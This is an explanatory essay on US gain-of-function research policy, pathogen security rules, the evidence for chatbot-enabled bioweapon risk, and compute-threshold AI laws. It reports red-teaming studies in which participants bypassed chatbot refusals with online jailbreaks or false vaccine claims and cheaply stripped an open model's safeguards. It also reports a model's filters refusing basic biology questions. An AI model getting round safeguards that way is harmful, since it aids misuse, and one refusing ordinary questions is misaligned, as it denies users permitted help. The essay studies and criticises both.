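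Two groups of scientists disagreed publicly about this research in the summer of 2014. The Cambridge Working Group wanted to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until there was a "quantitative, objective and credible assessment" of the risks and benefits, including a comparison with safer experiments. Scientists for Science, whose members included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that such research was essential and could be done safely. They added that nobody could weigh its risks and benefits accurately because its results were so often unexpected.

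Invented figures can illustrate the disagreement. Suppose that ten laboratories work on such viruses for ten years, that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a worker catching the virus, and that one such infection in ten starts a pandemic. The chance of a pandemic over the decade is then about 1% (100 laboratory-years × 0.001 × 0.1). If a pandemic would kill 10 million people, the expected death toll is 100,000. Someone who thinks good containment makes infections a hundred times rarer would put it at 1,000. Whichever estimate is right, the research would have to save more lives than that to be worthwhile, and they would have to be lives that safer research could not save.

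Every figure in this calculation is open to dispute, which supports Scientists for Science's argument against relying on such estimates. But uncertainty about benefits does not favour the riskier experiment, because safer experiments also produce unexpected findings. The Cambridge group's request for a comparison is easier to meet than its request for a numerical estimate, because a reviewer can ask whether a safer study would answer the same question without knowing exactly how many lives either would save. The 2013 framework already required this check for H5N1 research.

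The accidents also made it harder to defend the claim that the work was safe, because they had happened at institutions that should have had the best safety procedures in the country. Scientists for Science could reasonably answer that a mistake in shipping anthrax is poor evidence about a specialised flu laboratory. But safety still depended on people following procedures, so it was hard to rule out an accident by describing those procedures.

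Defenders of the ferret studies also argued that if health officials know which mutations let H5N1 spread between mammals, they can watch for them in wild strains and prepare countermeasures. Critics feared that the same knowledge would help a terrorist. The benefit is largest when the mutations are likely to arise in nature, so it is strongest for the projects that met the 2013 framework's first condition.

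### The 2017 framework and the 2024 policy

During the pause, the government commissioned much of the assessment that the Cambridge group had asked for. The National Academies held two international symposia, the contractor Gryphon Scientific delivered an analysis of risks and benefits in April 2016, and the biosecurity board made its recommendations that May. The White House issued guidance in January 2017. That December, the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a new review framework, which allowed funding to resume after a pause of just over three years.

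The 2017 framework replaced the three named groups of viruses with a general category, "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". It kept the basic design of the 2013 rules. Research that fit the description had to be reviewed, the project had to satisfy a set of principles, and officials above the funding agency took part in the decision because an agency might favor its own projects. The framework also kept the principle that researchers should not build a pathogen that was unlikely to arise naturally.

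COVID-19 revived the dispute. According to UNMC's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, the pandemic and concern about US-funded studies in Wuhan that had manipulated bat viruses prompted a new White House policy, published in May 2024. The bat viruses were only distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19. The policy merged the rules on dual-use research with those on pandemic pathogens and sent more experiments to special review, though fewer than a 2023 proposal that had worried many scientists would have.

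Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long criticised federal policy as too lax, gave the new version an A minus (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). He found it clearer and more specific than the old guidance but regretted that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects. Epstein identifies a more serious weakness. Although the 2024 policy sent more research to review, it dropped the principle about pathogens that nature is unlikely to produce, which had been one of the strongest reasons to refuse a project. A reviewer could therefore, in theory, approve work on such a pathogen if the expected benefits seemed large enough.

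### The 2025 order and the projects it stopped

On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and told officials to replace the 2024 policy. At the signing, NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, said that such research "does not protect us from pandemics" and could cause one through a leak. The main background to the order was the unresolved argument over whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory or from animals. No new experiment had prompted the order.

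The University of Maine's *Research Compliance* (2025) page reproduces part of the June 2025 notice in which NIH applied the order. The notice defined the work as research that makes any disease-causing agent or toxin more transmissible or more able to cause disease, which is much broader than research on flu viruses with pandemic potential. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order. Other experts called its wording vague and thought it might stop low-risk studies with high potential benefits, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

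By July 2025 NIH had suspended 40 projects. About half of them concerned tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Huxiu. Critics object that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. This objection is strong if the aim is to prevent pandemics, but weaker if the aim is to stop anyone from making a pathogen more harmful, since a treatment-resistant strain could still kill people who caught it. The report also mentions the suspension of antibody work with no direct connection to pathogens, a decision that is hard to justify by either aim.

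Besides covering research it didn't need to, the suspension may have missed risky projects. The American magazine Reason (2025) reported signs in September that NIH was still funding risky work on viruses. The order had promised a replacement policy within months, but those deadlines passed without one.

### The policy since July 2026

The replacement is dated July 20, 2026. In its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the United States Government (2026) prohibits federal funding for experiments that seek or achieve any of seven outcomes, or carry a substantial risk of one, if they could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes are:

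- making a biological agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or the effect of a vaccine against it
- making it resist drugs or escape detection
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

A footnote adds mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from reversed molecules.

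These outcomes closely resemble the seven kinds of experiment in the 2012 dual-use policy. The 2012 policy applied them to 15 listed agents, while the new one applies them to any agent that can harm people, animals, plants or the environment. An experiment of one of these kinds led to a review in 2012 and can now lead to a ban. The phrase about societal consequences is the main test for separating a dangerous experiment from a routine one. The policy's examples of such consequences include serious losses to agriculture and a surge of hospital admissions that impairs the health system.

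Projects that only "could potentially" lead to one of the outcomes may still receive funding. The researcher and the institution must first analyse the risks and benefits and plan changes that keep the work outside the ban. A new independent body then advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days, though an emergency or a national security need can shorten this to 30. Under the 2013 framework, officials could approve an experiment that made H5N1 more transmissible if it met all seven conditions. The 2026 policy has no such route for work that meets its definition of dangerous research.

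Researchers must judge whether their own projects raise concern, and the independent body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project raises none. A researcher who fails to recognise and report an unexpected dangerous result may lose current federal funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. A careful scientist who is unsure about an experiment therefore has good reason to drop it.

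Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, believes the policy is meant to chill all infectious-disease research. Its text describes life sciences research as necessary and does not prohibit work on essential medical products, so her claim about intent goes beyond the evidence. Her prediction that it will have that effect is more plausible. Lipsitch was less certain, saying the policy could in practice be anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

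The policy still allows a company that takes no federal money to do the prohibited experiments, and the government says it needs further legal authority to stop them. Purely computational work, such as designing a new pathogen, also remains allowed unless it involves a country, institution or person on a list of foreign concerns. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology argued that the government should spend money on safe facilities and training instead of prohibiting research that helps to detect and treat disease. A separate draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) comes closer to that suggestion. It would extend NIH's biosafety rules to all biological hazards and reduce paperwork for low-risk research. Better biosafety rules would also address the kind of accident that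 led to the 2014 pause.

In late 2026, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still lists the flagged research as paused. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the suspended projects remain paused until the agency has issued detailed guidance and the independent body exists. The policy gives two deadlines for the guidance, 120 days (November 17, 2026) and 180 days (January 16, 2027). Some of these projects have been on hold for well over a year while officials work out whether the ban applies to them.

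### What an earlier pathogen rule cost

Most arguments about the downsides of gain-of-function policy rely on predictions and individual projects. There are better measurements for an older set of American rules, which govern *select agents*, listed pathogens and toxins that could be used as weapons.

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, used a false letterhead to order three vials of plague bacteria by mail. No law prohibited him from owning them, and he eventually pleaded guilty to wire fraud. *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* (Morse, 2015) describes how Congress responded in 1996 with a law that led to the list of regulated agents and required laboratories to register before they shipped or received anything on it. Morse, a CDC scientist, helped design these rules.

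In 2001 somebody mailed anthrax spores through the US postal system, infecting 22 people and killing five. When the FBI asked for a list of laboratories that held the bacterium, the CDC's list was probably incomplete, because laboratories that had never transferred a sample did not have to register. Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 extended the rules to possession, barred several categories of people from access, and introduced background checks and tighter security. Brickley reported in *Sweeping controls on select agents* that officials predicted compliance would cost more than 1,500 institutions between $23,400 and $730,400 each in the following year.

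Dias and colleagues, a team led by Elizabeth Casman of Carnegie Mellon University, measured the effect on research in a 2010 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They counted papers on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus before and after 2002, and compared the numbers with US research funding. For comparison, they did the same with *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium not on the list. The first two columns of figures below are theirs, and the other two are calculated from them by division.

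| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Increase in cost per paper | Increase relative to *Klebsiella* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times | 3.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times | 1.5 times |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times | – |

The team concluded that select-agent research had become two to five times as expensive. The effect seems to have been smaller than that, since papers on *Klebsiella*, an unregulated bacterium, also became more expensive over the same period. One comparison organism is not enough to say exactly how much smaller.

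Casman learned the likely reasons from interviews. Some researchers said that paperwork had doubled the time their work took and that research money was going to cameras, guards and walls, Grant reports in *Biosecurity laws hobble research*. They had to record exact volumes even when they moved a sample between containers. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, had waited nine months for a sample of a virus that had killed an American soldier. However, the Army adds its own rules, so the federal laws account for only part of such delays.

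The study has other weaknesses. According to CIDRAP's *NEWS SCAN* (2010), the team could not match grants to particular papers. Morse adds that the researchers did not account for changes in the type of research, the rising price of laboratory animals and high-containment work, or universities charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. Funding also rose sharply after the anthrax letters. New laboratories and staff cost money before they produce papers, so some of the fall might have happened without any new rules.

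Under the rules, the number of papers per year rose and more authors and institutions joined the field, although many of the newcomers did not stay. International collaboration declined on anthrax but not on Ebola. The study supports the claim that the same money bought fewer papers, but not that the laws suppressed research overall. In a later survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of investigators said the government should regulate these agents.

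The benefits are harder to measure, because without comparable records from before the rules, nobody can tell how many thefts the rules prevented. Laboratories filed 727 reports of losses and accidental releases between 2004 and 2010, and none concerned a theft. Investigators confirmed one loss in 3,412 shipments. The rules also leave open some routes to a weapon. Somebody with microbiology training can isolate many of the listed agents from nature, and investigators traced the 2001 anthrax spores to a federal laboratory, where an insider could have had authorised access.

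Officials eventually made the rules more selective. The 2005 version had applied the same controls to every listed agent, which made work on the less dangerous ones needlessly difficult. In 2009 the biosecurity board recommended shortening the list or dividing it by risk, and a 2010 executive order required dividing it by risk. A federal panel then chose 13 agents for the strictest security, which included extra checks on employees with access to them.

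## Warnings that chatbots could help make biological weapons

The ferret studies caused alarm even though only a few highly trained teams could have carried them out. In 2023 governments heard warnings that chatbots such as ChatGPT might soon guide people with no scientific training through such work. The warnings rested mainly on a classroom exercise, a hackathon and one company's unpublished tests. Nobody involved published a comparison with what the same people could have found using a search engine, so readers could not tell how much danger the chatbots added.

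### The classroom exercise and the hackathon

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes an hour-long exercise in a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Three groups of three or four people, none with graduate training in science, asked chatbots including GPT-4 how somebody might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four viruses, outlined how scientists obtain them, and pointed to published protocols and commercial suppliers. Two groups got past occasional refusals with jailbreaks available online. The third group, which said it was worried about laboratory leaks, met no refusals.

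The abstract concludes that language models "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible as soon as they are credibly identified", but the rest of the paper is more careful. Soice and colleagues wrote that chatbots could not yet walk a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic, and that an attacker would probably fail to start one with any of the four viruses. They called the contagiousness of one of the four, the H5N1 from the ferret studies, questionable because the samples were small and the tests were on ferrets rather than people.

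They also described the exercise as qualitative, with no repeated prompts or detailed records. No group worked with search engines alone, and the students could search the web on their own devices, so the exercise does not show how much of what they learned required a chatbot. Nobody attempted laboratory work, so it also did not test whether a novice could have acted on the answers.

Soice and colleagues nevertheless proposed that outside experts test every new model larger than GPT-3 before the public gets access. They also wanted companies to screen all the DNA they make, and developers to leave the most dangerous publications out of training data. By their preliminary estimate, removing less than 1% of the papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, would eliminate nearly all the risk. They accepted that these models would be less useful to virologists.

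In October 2023 a team with the same senior scientist, Kevin Esvelt, followed up with a hackathon on Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, report that 17 people, from complete non-experts to biology graduate students, spent one to three hours pretending to be bioterrorists. Each questioned both Meta's own version of the model, which had safeguards, and a version nicknamed "Spicy", which developers had retrained not to refuse.

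The participants had to state their evil intentions openly. This was meant to imitate a future model with near-perfect safeguards, which would recognise and refuse any malicious request. Meta's version almost always refused, and Spicy almost always tried to help. Stripping the safeguards cost about $200, compared with an estimated $5 million to train the original model.

None of the participants obtained all the information they would have needed, though one came very close. Several lost a lot of time to false answers. The organisers scored the chat logs against a checklist they had compiled from scientific papers and other public sources. So experts could evidently find the information without a chatbot, but the organisers did not test whether novices could.

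The hackathon is good evidence that people can cheaply remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. But it compared a model that refuses with one that doesn't, so it doesn't show how much either adds to a search engine. Gopal and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that they had never claimed the information was otherwise unobtainable, only that chatbots make it easier to understand and use. That is plausible, but they didn't measure how much easier. One member of the team later agreed in an online discussion that including a group with only a search engine would have made the study substantially more rigorous. They also agreed that the study does not show that existing open models significantly increase the risk, but stood by the warning about future ones.

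### Amodei's forecast and its retelling

The most influential warning came from Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified before a US Senate subcommittee on July 25, 2023. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) described six months of tests with biosecurity experts. The tests examined whether models could supply knowledge that an attacker would not find on Google or in textbooks, which was the right baseline. The models could supply some of it, but "incompletely and unreliably".

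Amodei then extrapolated to models that did not yet exist. He said that if progress continued at the same pace, there was a substantial risk that models could supply all the missing pieces within two to three years, unless developers adopted "appropriate guardrails and mitigations".

He gave only an outline of the results and offered senators private briefings. He wrote that the officials and researchers Anthropic had already briefed all found the results "disquieting". Outsiders had to take the finding on trust, because Anthropic did not publish how often the models succeeded or whether anyone had spent as long looking for the same answers online. It could have published both and still kept the dangerous answers secret, as it had good reason to do.

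The condition about guardrails soon disappeared. It is missing from Amodei's spoken remarks as quoted in Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*, so he may have dropped it himself before journalists reported the warning. According to Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons*, Amodei "predicted" that malicious actors could use AI to help develop such weapons within two or three years. TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023) reports that senators of both parties expressed alarm.

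If the danger arises only when models lack safeguards, a government can require safeguards. When the warning is repeated without that condition, the danger seems to come from capable models as such, and the obvious response is to restrict them.

That autumn the White House issued an executive order on AI. Among other things, it set reporting duties tied to training compute and called for safeguards against the use of AI to engineer dangerous biological materials and for a report on open-weight models. Two days later, Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of "AI-formulated bioweapons that could endanger the lives of millions", according to Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*.

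### Proposals to restrict open-weight models

Safeguards offered the least protection on open-weight models, because users could easily remove them, as the hackathon had shown. The Decoder reported that the geneticist Nikki Teran called for developers not to release weights at all. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought the risks were overstated and feared that regulation would leave a few corporations in control of AI.

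Gopal and colleagues proposed a liability rule, which is narrower than a ban. Developers who released a model's weights, or failed to protect them from theft, would be liable for any catastrophe above a set number of deaths or amount of damage, whoever used the model to cause it. They would have to carry insurance, as owners of nuclear power plants do, and insurers would charge more for models that were more capable in biology.

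As a hypothetical example, if insurers believed that a model had a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of contributing to a $1 trillion disaster, a fair premium would be $10 million a year. At 1 in 1,000, it would be $1 billion, and hardly anyone would release a model. The scheme would restrict dangerous models more than harmless ones if insurers could tell them apart. In 2023 they had no good measurements for doing so, and a nervous insurer could have set premiums high enough to act as a ban.

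*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, brought the proposals to a wider audience. It recommended that developers assess the risks before releasing weights, and argued that some future models would be too dangerous to release, at least initially. A footnote said the paper was not claiming that existing models were too risky.

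### What the critics found

In the November 2023 essay *Propaganda or Science*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn followed every citation on biological risk in that policy paper and found that the paper's case depended mainly on Anthropic's undisclosed results and the MIT classroom exercise.

Some citations also left out their sources' caveats. The policy paper cited *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) for the claim that models could help non-experts obtain biological weapons, but the 2023 paper leaves open whether current models teach dual-use topics any better than search engines do. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, cited the classroom exercise to support its statement that chatbots can give step-by-step instructions for creating deadly pathogens. Soice and colleagues had written that the students ran out of time to ask for such instructions.

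1a3orn proposed two requirements for any argument that open models should be banned because of biological weapons:

- The models must provide something that people cannot easily get elsewhere, for example from the internet or textbooks.
- Lack of that information must be a serious obstacle to making a weapon. If the real difficulty is laboratory skill or materials, better information changes little.

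The first requirement is hard to dispute. 1a3orn pointed out that if web search had first appeared in 2020, a researcher could have warned, in almost the same words as Gopal and colleagues, that it made dangerous knowledge easier to use. Few people would have accepted that as a reason to ban search engines.

A chatbot that helps only with planning could make a biological attack more likely, even if laboratory work is by far the bigger obstacle. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of making a sound plan and then a 2% chance of carrying it out in the laboratory. The overall chance of success is 1%. Perfect laboratory skills would raise it to 50%, while perfect planning advice would raise it only to 2%. That is still twice the original chance, which matters if a successful attack could kill millions.

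*Propaganda or Science* describes the policy paper as an argument for banning powerful open models, but omits the paper's footnote on existing models. In the comments, 1a3orn conceded that the distinction between current and future models deserved more attention. 1a3orn also suggested that the charity Open Philanthropy, which had funded much of this research, might have wanted a particular result. Commenters who worked for its grantees replied that it rarely told them what to study. Open Philanthropy had also funded the institute where a researcher wrote that knowledge is not the main barrier to a biological weapon. The missing comparison would be a flaw regardless of who funded the work.

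*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) develops the same objection into a six-step framework for assessing *marginal risk*, the risk that open models add beyond that of existing technology, such as web search or closed models. The paper uses the framework to grade seven earlier studies of misuse, including the hackathon.

| What a full analysis should cover | Did Gopal and colleagues cover it? |
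|---|---|
| The threat: who would attack, and how | At least in part |
| The risk that exists without open models | No |
| The defences that exist without open models | At least in part |
| Evidence that open models add to the risk | No |
| How easily society could defend against the added risk | No |
| Uncertainties and assumptions | No |

Six of the seven studies were incomplete. Kapoor and colleagues stressed that an incomplete study may still be correct but cannot by itself show an added risk. For sexual images made without the subject's consent, however, they concluded that open models had already added considerable risk and that defences were weak. They also noted that their method does not weigh risks against the benefits of release and cannot account for dangers that nobody has thought of.

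By then, two teams had compared language models with the internet. Mouton, Lucas and Guest at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, and Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI published their studies in early 2024. According to Kapoor and colleagues, both found that language models did not give significantly more access than the internet to the information needed for an attack. Both studies covered planning and finding information but included no laboratory work. Neither proved that the models gave no help, because a result that is not statistically significant can hide a real effect.

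### The case against waiting for proof

In the comments on the essay, several people who wanted early restrictions agreed that existing models gave a bioterrorist little help and that nobody had run the right experiments, but they were worried about later models. A developer can withdraw a closed model or add a filter once somebody proves it dangerous, but cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

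They also argued that biology is dual-use, so a model good enough to help substantially with curing cancer will probably be able to help with making pathogens too. Defenders of open models expect them to speed up medical research, and it would be inconsistent to forecast large benefits while judging the dangers only by today's models. 1a3orn could answer that this supports testing each new generation of models but does not show when a government should start restricting them.

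*When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released* estimates that openly releasing models that significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause around 100,000 more deaths per year in expectation than if only closed, well-guarded models had this ability. Most of these expected deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic as lethal as COVID-19.

The stated inputs give slightly less than that total. The estimate assumes that COVID-19 killed about 30 million people, so an added 0.1% chance per year of a similar pandemic would mean 30,000 expected deaths per year. The text puts the added chance at "somewhat more than 0.1%", so the rest must come from a higher probability or deadlier pandemics. It describes the figure as quite uncertain because it depends heavily on how many competent bioterrorists there are. But even a tenth of the figure would justify considerable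 caution about a model that had reached this level, though nobody had shown that any open model had.

Some biosecurity researchers withhold further evidence for fear of helping an attacker. A commenter who worked at SecureBio, the organisation of several hackathon authors, said this secrecy makes the researchers' behaviour easier to understand, but admitted that it also makes their mistakes harder to correct. 1a3orn replied that people who want laws based on secret information should make the rest of their reasoning unusually open and pay critics to examine it.

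### Why NTIA advised monitoring

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, wrote the report that the executive order had requested. The agency received 332 public comments and considered three options: restricting the release of model weights, monitoring the risks, and accepting or promoting openness. The report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024), recommends monitoring.

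NTIA adopted the idea of marginal risk and found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. It also thought an early ban would stop outside researchers from studying the models whose risks were in dispute, and might drive investment and talent abroad, while other countries could go on releasing similar models. Some commenters argued that the US Constitution protects publishing model weights as speech.

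Under the plan, the government would collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and restrict access if the risks became serious enough. Open models tend to match the abilities of closed models within months or years, so officials could test the leading closed models and prepare before an equally capable open one appeared.

NTIA admitted two problems with this advice. Evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after someone had released a dangerous model, which is what advocates of early action feared. The government also lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks, so the advice depended on an institution that did not yet exist.

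The report overstates the reassuring evidence when it says that no current model helps more with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons tasks than information on the internet does. A few lines earlier, it calls the comparison between open models and search engines unclear, which is closer to what researchers had shown by 2024.

Even so, the advice fitted the evidence better than a ban would have. It was to respond to the 2023 warnings by measuring the danger, and to keep a restriction available in case the measurements showed that the danger was serious.

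### A trial in a real laboratory

The randomized trial by Hong and colleagues, published in February 2026, included the comparison that the 2023 studies lacked, as well as laboratory work. Novices with AI completed the core tasks no more often than those with only the internet. This main result gives no sign of the large effect that many people had expected. Specialists and skilled forecasters surveyed for the study had predicted completion rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. Both predictions were too high, and the error was much larger for the AI group.

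The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended almost every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025). But Hong and colleagues tested several tasks and two sets of participants, so one such result could be due to chance. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

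A step-by-step analysis suggests the AI helped people get started. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Under the pooled model behind their 1.4-fold estimate, the probability that AI helps at all with a typical task of this kind is 85.5%, so a small benefit seems more likely than none. Given the estimate's upper limit, a very large benefit from these models is unlikely.

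The participants' experience helps explain the gap between the chatbots' strong test scores and their modest effect. The models often gave wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA, and novices could not easily spot the errors. People who used the AI more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show people what to do with their hands.

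Amodei's forecast of two to three years from July 2023 pointed to the period from July 2025 to July 2026. The trial ran around the start of that period, from June to August 2025, with the safety classifiers off, and the leading models could not fill in all the missing pieces for most novices. This does not settle the whole forecast, because the trial did not test the models of 2026 or people with scientific training. Participants had only four hours of instruction in using AI, so the trial may have understated the help a determined attacker would get. It may also have understated the obstacles, since the organisers provided the laboratory and the materials and simplified some tasks.

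### Filters that block harmless questions

Companies have become more cautious as their models have improved. With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic went beyond the precautionary safeguards that it and other developers had added in 2025. A company spokesperson, Paruul Maheshwary, said that models were now better at real scientific tasks and that malicious actors could use them for "highly risky biological research". Maheshwary did not say that anyone had measured how much the models would help such actors.

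Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with extra guardrails. Within a day, news outlets were covering the filters, including The News International in *Why Anthropic’s Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026). Fable 5 would not explain what causes hay fever, how asthma medicine works or how bacteria become resistant to antibiotics, according to AIChief's *Claude Fable dodges the powerhouse of the cell*, which draws on reporting by The Verge. It did answer "what is cancer" and "what is DNA". Anthropic said the filters were deliberately conservative.

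The filters are *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check each request before it reaches the main model. They were meant to keep people from using Fable 5's greater skill on dangerous projects, but they also blocked questions about textbook facts. In Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, could answer a flagged request instead, and it usually answered the blocked questions correctly. This made the blocks less disruptive for users, but it also shows that blocking a question about hay fever protected nobody.

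Some over-blocking is almost inevitable when attackers are rare. If one biology question in 100,000 comes from an attacker, a classifier that catches it but wrongly flags 1% of harmless questions will block about 1,000 harmless questions for every malicious one. The classifier also can't simply rely on stated intentions. In the MIT exercise, students who claimed to be working on a vaccine often got answers that the chatbot had just refused to give. A filter that isn't fooled by such claims has to block some requests from real vaccine researchers.

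The filters also made it harder to find out how capable Fable 5 was, which is evidence needed to design better safeguards. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported in June that several independent organisations could not evaluate the model fully because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Some evaluators also withheld their private test questions because Anthropic required all users to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days.

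Anthropic later loosened the filters. According to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, over several weeks it rewrote the rules for what the classifier should allow, with expert advice, and then retrained the classifier. The new version also had to withstand attempts to get round it, and it still blocks some low-risk questions as a safety margin.

Anthropic could rewrite its rules within weeks because it could see what they blocked and did not need anyone else's consent to change them. The negotiators who fixed the export controls on intrusion software had neither advantage and took four years. But a company's filter covers only that company's models, and does not restrict an open-weight model whose users have removed its safeguards.

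The revision helped people with everyday questions more than it helped scientists. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional research in these fields or for drug development. Anthropic plans to give vetted researchers fuller access. On its help page for Fable 5 and the later Fable 5.1, it still tells users to expect a weaker model to answer a "large fraction" of the biology questions it considers dual-use.

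## Training-compute thresholds as a stand-in for dangerous capability

Anthropic could see which questions its filter blocked and retrain it within weeks, but a legislature has to state in advance which models its law covers. In 2023 there was no agreed test for whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, so governments used a proxy, *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model. Their thresholds range from 10^23 operations to 10^26 (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), and most of the laws that use them require developers to provide information but don't restrict what they may release.

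### Why governments count operations

A developer can estimate the number before training starts, using a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the computers perform about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Training it therefore took about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion operations, or 3.8 × 10^25. That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below the American threshold of 10^26.

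*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four features that make compute attractive to policymakers. Large data centres are hard to hide, governments can block access to chips, officials can count chips and the operations they perform, and only a few companies make the hardware. Data and algorithms have none of these advantages, because people can copy them easily and in secret.

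President Biden's executive order of October 2023 defined the models of concern by what they could do, such as making it much easier for non-experts to create biological weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks or evading human control. It told the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for deciding which developers had to report to the government. Until the department did so, the order used training compute instead of capability, and the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. The department had not finalised its own conditions when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

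None of the chatbots behind the 2023 warnings reached the main threshold of 10^26 operations. By the formula, the largest version of Llama 2, the model used in the hackathon, took about 8 × 10^23 (70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens). OpenAI has not published a figure for GPT-4, but outside estimates are around 2 × 10^25. A threshold above existing models makes sense for a warning about future ones, but no experiment supported 10^26 in particular. The MIT team had proposed outside testing for every model larger than GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10^23 operations, so following their advice would have made the threshold roughly 300 times lower.

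The lower threshold for biological models addressed a different danger. Models trained mainly on DNA or protein sequences are design tools for specialists, and they are usually much smaller than chatbots. The threshold covered some of them, including ESM3, a protein model released in 2024 and trained with about 10^24 operations. But it did not apply to the kind of model that the students and hackathon participants had questioned, because chatbots learn mainly from ordinary text.

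### Reporting duties and restrictions

| Rule | Line | What a developer above the line must do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological-sequence models | Tell the government about training plans, security and safety tests | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents | In force |
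| California SB 1047 | 10^26 and a training cost above $100 million | Write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, pay for audits, withhold models that pose an unreasonable risk | Vetoed September 2024 |
| US control on model weights, January 2025 | 10^26, closed models only | Obtain a licence before sending the weights to most countries | Rescission announced May 2025 |
| California SB 53, 2025 | 10^26, with further duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish safety information and report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
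| New York RAISE Act, 2025 | 10^26 | Publish a safety plan and report incidents within 72 hours | Signed December 2025 |

The 2023 order did not stop anyone from training or releasing a model. If its threshold was in the wrong place, the main effects were some needless paperwork or some missing information.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and its developer must assess and reduce that risk. But a developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its capabilities or reach. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new act of parliament. These provisions let officials correct for cases where the threshold covers a safe model or misses a dangerous one, provided they have the evidence and use the powers.

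SB 1047 would have prohibited releasing a covered model if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties. The training-compute threshold determined which developers had to judge whether their model posed such a risk, and they could not release it if they judged that it did. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the bill also placed duties on auditors and companies that rent out computing power, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to developers.

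California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and that smaller, specialised ones might be equally or more dangerous. He was faulting the threshold for covering too few models, whereas many of the bill's opponents in the industry had complained that it would burden harmless work.

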